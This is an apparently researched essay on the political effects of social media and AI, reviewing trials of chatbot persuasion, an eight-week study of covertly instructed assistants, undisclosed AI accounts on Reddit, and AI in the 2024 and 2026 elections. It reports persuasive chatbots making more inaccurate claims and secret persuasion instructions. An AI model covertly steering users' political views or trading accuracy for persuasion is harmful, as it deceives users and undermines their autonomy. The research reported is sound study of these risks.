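Social media cut the cost of publishing to almost nothing and made distribution depend on software that predicts what each user will look at. By 2020 well over three billion people used it, most of them on phones. Fast mobile networks reached different places at different times, which gave researchers a new way to study their effects. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined maps of network coverage with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As a check, they used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and so delays network construction.

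As internet coverage spread in a region, approval of the government fell, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. The fall was steeper where the state censored newspapers and television. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populists gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. There is no persuasion rate because the network carried every kind of message.

Part of this looks like epistemic resilience. When journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies, people in regions with fast mobile internet became more likely to say that their government was corrupt, and they tended to be right where officials had been hiding money. A fall in trust is harmful only if the government deserved more trust than it got. The turn to populists is harder to interpret. It may reflect a justified loss of faith in the established parties or a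 weakness for their rivals' promises, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

### Russian accounts in 2016

Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran thousands of social media accounts whose operators posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and let researchers see whom they followed. In the last month of the campaign, these people could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

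One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were strong Republicans who would have voted for Donald Trump anyway. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes.

This is good evidence against the Twitter campaign having swayed large numbers of people, but it cannot show that the Russian effort as a whole had no effect. Exposure was not random, and the study did not cover Facebook, where the company's posts may have reached 126 million people. It also left out the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which ordinary news media reported for weeks. Trump's victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes in three states, and a survey of 1,500 people could not detect a shift that small.

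### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

For the next presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Meta paid for the work and controlled access to the data, but it could not veto the findings. In one experiment, more than 40,000 people saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of in the order chosen by the algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility to the other party measurably changed.

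Other experiments had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds reduced both the news they saw and what they knew about it. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users did not make their views less extreme. In the largest intervention, Allcott and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. Those who left Facebook knew less about current events and may have been less inclined to believe false stories. They may also have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but this result just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

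These were large, careful trials, and they count against the claim that the ranking algorithm was making each user more extreme week by week. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in everyone's feed. The ordinary feed used for comparison was therefore cleaner than usual.

### Why changing one feed cannot show what feeds do to a society

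A deeper limit would remain even in a perfect trial of this kind. Suppose a person's hostility to the other party depends on two things:

y = a × x + b × X

Here x is 1 if the person has an algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and X is the share of the population that has one. The number a is the effect of the person's own feed, and b is the combined effect of other people having such feeds, for example through angrier friends, politicians who have learned that insults spread, and newspapers that write headlines to match.

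An experiment that turns off the algorithm for some tens of thousands of the roughly 200 million American users measures a, the effect of a person's own algorithmic feed on their hostility. It doesn't measure b, the effect of the algorithm's use across the country, because that use hardly changes. Abolishing the algorithm for everybody would lower hostility by a + b. If a is zero and b is ten points, every trial will find no effect, although the algorithm has made the whole country ten points more hostile. The people in both groups live among the same angry friends and vote for the same politicians, so comparing them doesn't reveal the harm. The comparison would miss a benefit in the same way, and b may just as well be zero or negative.

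Studies that compare whole places capture more of the influence people have on one another. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when anti-refugee posts surged on a German far-right party's Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with more Facebook users. The link disappeared in weeks when Facebook or the local internet had a serious outage. An outage also cuts off a person's friends, so this design captures the effect of people encouraging one another. Like other natural experiments, it still misses any effect the medium had on the country as a whole.

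*A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2023) collected 496 studies. Most linked digital media to more political participation and to people getting more information, particularly in autocracies and new democracies. Most also linked digital media to lower trust in institutions, and many to polarisation and support for populists, above all in established democracies. The review supports the view that the same medium can help citizens under censorship and harm those who already had a free press. However, most of the studies were correlational, and the review does not show how large these effects are because it counted the direction of results rather than averaging their size.

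### Platform moderation before generative AI

American law let platforms decide what to remove. In 1995, while Congress was debating a bill against online indecency, Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a milder alternative, which the House adopted by 421 votes to 4, as Hazlett and Sosa recount. The courts struck down the ban on indecency, but the Cox-Wyden text survived as Section 230, under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post and may remove what it finds objectionable. Facebook needed no licence, unlike a radio station in 1939, and became one of the most powerful chokepoints in history without any public duty of fairness.

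The companies were slow to use this power, and slowest in the countries where they earned the least. In Myanmar, where many people used the internet mainly through Facebook, soldiers and nationalist monks spent years posting that the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, were vermin and invaders. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook removed the army chief's account a year later and admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Nobody has estimated how many attacks the posts caused, and an army intent on expelling the Rohingya could have done so without them.

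After 2016 the large platforms hired tens of thousands of moderators, took down networks of fake accounts and paid outside fact-checkers. In experiments, fact-checkers' labels reduce both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by roughly a quarter. But readers may also assume that stories without a label have been checked. Removing accounts seems to do more. After the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, and McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation then declined, even among users who had followed those accounts but were not suspended themselves.

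Moderators also made mistakes. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the COVID-19 virus, then reversed the policy when scientists and the American government began to take a laboratory origin more seriously. Such reversals reduced trust in the platforms, particularly among conservatives, who suspected political bias. Moderation also depended on the support of the platforms' owners. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within weeks had dismissed many of its moderators and restored accounts that the previous management had banned.

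### Single campaigns and sustained sources

Klapper's theory still describes most election campaigns well. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on leaflets, calls and visits, and its best estimate of their average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people, and the average advertisement moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point. In 2006 the governor of Texas let researchers randomise the timing of about $2 million of broadcast advertising. Support for him rose noticeably where the advertisements ran, but the effect disappeared within about a week.

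Fox News, NTV and Coughlin had larger effects, and repetition is one likely reason. An advertisement lasts thirty seconds, and later ones soon displace its effect. A regular viewer may watch a channel for hours a week for years, so each new broadcast arrives before the effect of the last has worn off. Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested this by paying regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month in 2020. The viewers were committed conservatives, whom Klapper would have expected to resist, yet they learned new facts and changed some of their opinions. Two months later, after most had gone back to Fox News, the changes had largely disappeared.

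Trust matters too. People discount advertisements because they know who paid for them, but they turn to a favourite channel for news. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that Rwandans considered the radio station RTLM a credible source of news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda.

The third condition is a lack of opposing messages. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, as they did in Erie County. Fox News had a smaller effect where viewers had more channels, and mobile internet did the most damage to governments that had kept criticism out of the older media. The Nazis gained from radio only once their opponents could not use it.

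These explanations are plausible, but the real contrast may be smaller than the two groups of studies suggest. Researchers chose to study Fox News and RTLM because people already believed they were powerful, and journals are more likely to publish striking effects. The campaign experiments come closer to covering everything campaigns do, including what fails. The two groups also measure different things. A trial of one leaflet measures what a little more persuasion adds for voters who have already heard a great deal, whereas the study of NTV compares people who had an opposition channel with people who had none. Chatbots, which some people now consult every day and trust, could turn out to resemble either the campaigns or the broadcasters.

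## Experiments on AI persuasion, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who runs a chatbot can make it argue a case by adding a few lines of hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that name the position and suggest how to defend it. The model processes the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, so it can answer an objection the person has just raised, which a pamphlet or broadcast cannot do.

In most survey experiments on AI persuasion, people chat with a model for a few minutes, while a control group chats about something unrelated to politics. This design gives a good estimate of the effect of a persuasive conversation once it has started, but not of how often people would have one if nobody paid them to.

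### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Agreement was measured on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of ten points means average agreement was ten points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

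Talking with an AI model persuaded people more than reading a message from it. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. A month after talking with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

Extra training produced the largest gains. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They report in their preprint that this raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial version of GPT-4o. They put the largest gain from training at 51%. Commercial models, which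 their developers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points.

The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners rate highly did worse than the bare instruction. One was recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

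Making models bigger helped less. Ten times as much computing power in a model's original training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI changed the later stages of training. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore does not need the largest model, and a company might make its model more persuasive without intending to.

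### More claims, more errors

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. This is a correlation, but it held across models, instructions and training methods.

The claims also tended to become less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points. Their conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per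 conversation in the average condition.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign with plenty of true points to make could be persuasive without giving up accuracy.

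People could not tell, however, how much of what they heard was false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people after a conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. People who heard many false claims felt they had learned a lot, as did people who heard many true ones.

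### Personal data adds little

Many people fear that AI will study each voter's weaknesses and tailor a message to them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) described such a "manipulation machine" and tested the idea in four studies of political adverts matched to people's personalities.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They gave models each person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine personal details such as age and political party, and used the same data to choose between draft replies. Across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and no method added more than one point. A campaign would gain about as much by getting 5% more people to have the conversation.

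Other studies of personalized persuasion had mixed results. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model had information about its opponents' backgrounds. It increased people's agreement more often than human debaters did, according to the research review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). The review also cites experiments in which messages based on a person's profile were more persuasive than generic ones, even when people knew about the tailoring, and in which people rated adverts that matched their personality as more persuasive. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

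The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Rating an advert as persuasive is different from changing one's mind after seeing it. A contest between a well-informed machine and a human debater reflects all the differences between them, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing the same model with and without it. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison with a far larger sample, so their estimate deserves the most weight.

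Even without a profile, the model could read what people wrote during the conversation and respond to it. The 0.43 points measure what personal data added to that, so the result does not mean that adapting to a person is useless.

If the same facts move most people, a persuader does not need personal data on each voter, and laws that protect such data would do little to stop one. The usual fear about the use of personal data therefore seems misdirected. Opponents could also prepare answers to the arguments that work best. But even generic arguments can be made in private conversations, so opponents would often not know which false claims a person had heard.

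### Candidates, petitions and conspiracy theories

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts, measured on a 0-to-100 scale of candidate ratings, are about four times the effect of traditional adverts in 2016 and 2020.

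Chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. After the American conversations, the share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers barred the pro-Poilievre chatbot from using facts, its effect fell to 2.5 points, but the same ban made no clear difference to the pro-Carney chatbot's effect. In the United States, chatbots also made their candidate's existing supporters say they were more likely to vote.

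Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and nobody checked how they eventually voted. The researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots' claims were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

Saying you support a cause takes little effort, so researchers also tested whether chatbots could persuade people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share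 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made people more likely to give money they had earned in the study to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Relying on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

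Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to mobilise its existing supporters without converting anyone, and opinion surveys would largely miss the effect. However, signing a petition is a small act, and these participants were already being paid for their attention.

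Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for their belief, which a general fact-check cannot do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that these conversations cut belief by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. In later experiments, AI has also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

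### Chatbots against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with people who had strong incentives to do well. The chatbots moved their partners by about 13 points on the agreement scale, compared with 4.7 for ordinary British adults and 6.9 for professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved their partners by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending about eight paid hours preparing.

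The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that AI has reduced the time and effort needed to produce arguments more than it has improved their quality.

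Among people who had opposed the chatbot's position, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34% for the human persuaders. The 48% includes some people who would have changed their answer anyway, so it is not a persuasion rate. It also covers only people who had agreed to a conversation and who answered minutes later.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Because some of the effect lasted this long, it is unlikely that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The same pattern appeared when the chatbots competed with canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, but neither had a detectable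 effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

People also don't usually campaign by typing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with human campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Among 5,267 people, the chatbot was no more persuasive. The experiment used an older model than the contest with debaters, so a current chatbot might do better. But a campaign that can hold someone's attention for only half a minute may still prefer a video.

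### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, somebody arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could steer the public by quietly instructing its assistant to persuade users when an opportunity arose.

Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the service through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

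The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot on any subjects they liked. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the talk had already turned to something like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

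The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. Even so, only a third of the covert group had come across the topic after five weeks. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across it.

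Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069). One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, while the covert campaign shifted it by one point, which could be due to chance.

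The covert result is about as large as the effect of a campaign advert, and far below the average of 0.45 SD that Velez and colleagues cite from nine trials in which chatbots argued against conspiracy theories. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

People in the covert campaign group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and that it was trying to persuade them, each by about 0.1 SD. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a similar amount, although they used it no less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also annoy more of them.

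### Why the covert campaign did so little

The simplest explanation is that many people never heard the argument. If the campaign had no effect on the 40% who never met the topic, the whole average effect came from the other 60%:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per person reached

Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting people as reached only if the chatbot argued the side it was assigned. The covert instructions raised the share of people reached in this sense by 51 percentage points, and the effect per person reached comes to 0.068 SD. On either estimate, reaching everyone with the same brief remarks would have closed at most about a tenth of the gap with the open conversation, so limited exposure explains only part of the difference.

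The argument was also very short. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. People in the covert group averaged about 2.2 conversations that mentioned the subject, so they read roughly 120 words about it over eight weeks. A regular viewer of a partisan news channel gets much more repetition in one evening.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people in the covert group had last read about basic income days or weeks before the final survey. Among those who had an opportunity to discuss it within 24 hours of that survey, the average effect was 0.099 SD. This subgroup was not random, so the figure is only suggestive.

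Such effects can fade quickly. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly argued that it was good for mental health. Views moved by 0.17 SD, so covert instructions can work when the conversation is about the right subject. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 SD after nine weeks, close to the covert effect per person reached. The researchers had planned a second survey to test this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

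The models themselves were persuasive. Participants used DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate test with people from a survey panel, a single conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had also found Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than rivals from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Both panel results were well above the 0.36 SD for voters who had used the service for three months. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to suspect that paid panels, which supplied the participants for much of this research, make AI look more persuasive than it would be among other people.

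More exposure did not clearly increase persuasion either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions heard more than twice as many persuasive remarks as the third with the lowest, but their views moved no further. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect from repetition.

### From one conversation to a whole public

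Suppose 5% of a public had one open conversation of the kind that Velez and colleagues tested, and nobody else was affected. The average shift would be

0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018 SD

This effect would move a person with the median opinion to about the 50.7th percentile. It is about half the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion on a group in which everyone used the chatbot. About 9% of the public would need to have an open conversation to match the covert campaign's effect.

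The calculation assumes that the 5% would respond like the people in the experiment, who had signed up for a long study of AI and had used the service for weeks. It also assumes that the vote takes place the same day. If only about 14% of the effect survived for several months, as in the contest with debaters, the average shift would be about 0.0025 SD. The calculation also leaves out people passing the arguments on to friends, which would raise the figure, and hearing the other side, for example from a rival's chatbot, which would lower it.

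The experiment also exposed each participant to arguments against their own view, whereas a campaign argues for one side. The open conversation moved opponents of basic income by 0.22 SD and supporters by 0.42 SD. If a campaign reached 5% of the public, all of them opposed to its position, the average shift across the whole public would therefore be 0.011 SD for a campaign in favour of basic income and 0.021 SD for one against it.

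Even 5% may be hard to reach. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit participants and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. They asked for months of participation, much more than a short chat, but they also offered payment, which a campaign would not usually do.

People also dislike the idea of AI canvassing. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a person would contact them, and others that a chatbot would. On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated the chatbot about 0.6 points less acceptable. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

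Yet they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. In Britain, people who usually avoid talking about politics responded relatively better to the chatbot, perhaps because it spares them an awkward encounter with a person. The experiment measured reactions to a description, so people might object more strongly or less strongly after a real conversation. The results suggest that campaigns that openly use chatbots will lose trust, but they do not show that resentment will keep people from listening.

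Disliking AI persuasion also doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. More specific warnings may work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short lesson in AI literacy gave some protection.

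### What the experiments leave out

Each of these experiments tested one conversation or one chatbot at a time. Outside an experiment, a person might encounter the same claim from a chatbot, a search summary and many machine-run accounts, and take their agreement as confirmation. The sources might instead contradict one another, which could make people more careful. Adding up the effects of single conversations cannot show which would happen.

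The longest experiment lasted three months, including the period before the persuasion began, whereas people listened to Coughlin or watched Fox News for years. Small monthly shifts could add up over a decade, or each could fade before the next. The weekly surveys in the covert experiment were too imprecise to detect a very slow build-up.

Trust may matter more after years of use. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants had used the service for only four weeks and knew they were in a study. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which personalisation made users more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which people hear a view on an election from an AI companion that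 they have used for years and that remembers their family troubles. Personal data made an unfamiliar chatbot slightly more persuasive in a nine-minute conversation, but that is weak evidence about the effect of a long-term companion.

The covert experiment is also weak evidence about people who bring up politics themselves. A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade them, because it can answer at length without seeming to push the subject on them. Velez and colleagues expect such people to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That may be true of those who want to argue, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar ballot measure may have no settled opinion on it. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

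## AI in elections and influence campaigns, 2023 to November 2026

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. Most such forecasts relied on the fact that AI had made false text, images and audio almost free to produce. That fact concerns the volume of false material, and doesn't establish its reach (how many people see it) or its effect on what they believe and how they vote. Commentators often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about the others.

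### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case on WIRED magazine's list of AI use in that year's elections. In half of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. Candidates and their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted to improve their material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate who lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals.

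Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, making the same content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known case, New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it just as easily. The FCC fined the man responsible $6 million.

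People also deceived voters without AI. Somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content in the American election. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

The cost estimates cover only the fakes that people chose to make, so they are less reassuring than they look. At $300 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI and almost nothing with it. AI therefore offers little to a campaign that wants one good recording and a lot to one that wants thousands of distinct messages, provided it can get people to see them.

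Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it can. They argued before the elections that distribution is the bottleneck for influence campaigns, since AI cuts the cost of making a message but not of delivering it. Demand is also limited. People look for claims that fit what they already think and forgive poor quality in them, so extra false material mostly reaches a small group of partisans who already consumed plenty of it.

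Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They add that even a campaign that reaches many people will find it difficult to change their minds, because most voters have settled loyalties and hear from many sources. Writing ten times as many articles therefore changes more votes only if it raises the campaign's reach, the share of people open to its message, or the persuasion rate.

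Other counts from 2024 were also low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 AI fakes that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

### Missing cases and weak tools

All these counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their list may have many gaps, although a second list, which the German Marshall Fund compiled over a longer period, had only 133 entries. Both lists mostly contain images, audio and video, and machine-written text is much harder to spot. Over several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to try to change their views.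 The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

This is a strong objection to using the lists to measure volume. It matters less for reach, because a fake that millions of people see will probably also reach someone who can expose it. The lists could still have missed many private conversations or small-group messages.

A second objection is that the tools of 2024 were weak. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, to the public in December 2024, a month after the American election. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions in the last weeks of the campaign. The 2024 elections were therefore a poor test of convincing video and barely a test of chatbots that argue with voters. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that better tools do not increase demand, and they list earlier warnings that did not come true, including those about OpenAI's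 GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. But GPT-2 struggled to stay on one subject for a page, so the failed warnings about it are weak evidence about its successors.

The case people most often cite against the sceptics comes from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Slovak law bans campaigning just before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with about 23%.

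A single recording can evidently reach many people at the right moment, so the number of recordings did not matter here. The recording's effect on voters is unknown, because nobody compared those who heard it with similar voters who did not. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that its influence is unproven, and that writers who blame the recording overlook the distrust and political falsehoods already widespread in Slovakia.

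### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI cautiously in 2024. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, says in Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026) that campaigns used it more to work faster than to persuade voters. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns feared that journalists and the public would react badly. Harper's colleague Isabel Linzer told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since made the practice seem normal.

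The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By late May 2026, it had found at least $19.7 million for the 2026 election cycle (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September, it had identified 164 ads and almost $80 million in spending. By 11 October, the totals had reached 220 videos and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, Deck reported a final total of $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

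These figures are probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified AI ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and AI visuals, so it will have missed ads that used AI discreetly. The figures also cover much more than deepfakes, because an ad counts if AI supplied a stock shot of a handshake.

The increase from 2024 is so large mainly because the starting point was close to zero. In late May, AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns had spent on ads for Congress and governorships. Total political ad spending had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. The September figure for AI ads was less than 3% of that total, even though it includes almost four more weeks of spending.

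The $137 million spent on 220 videos averages about $620,000 per video. Very little of that can have gone on generating the pictures. Campaigns spent it on airtime and online placement, so the totals are best understood as a rough measure of the reach they bought. This fits the distribution argument, since AI made the videos cheap to produce but campaigns still had to pay to show them to voters.

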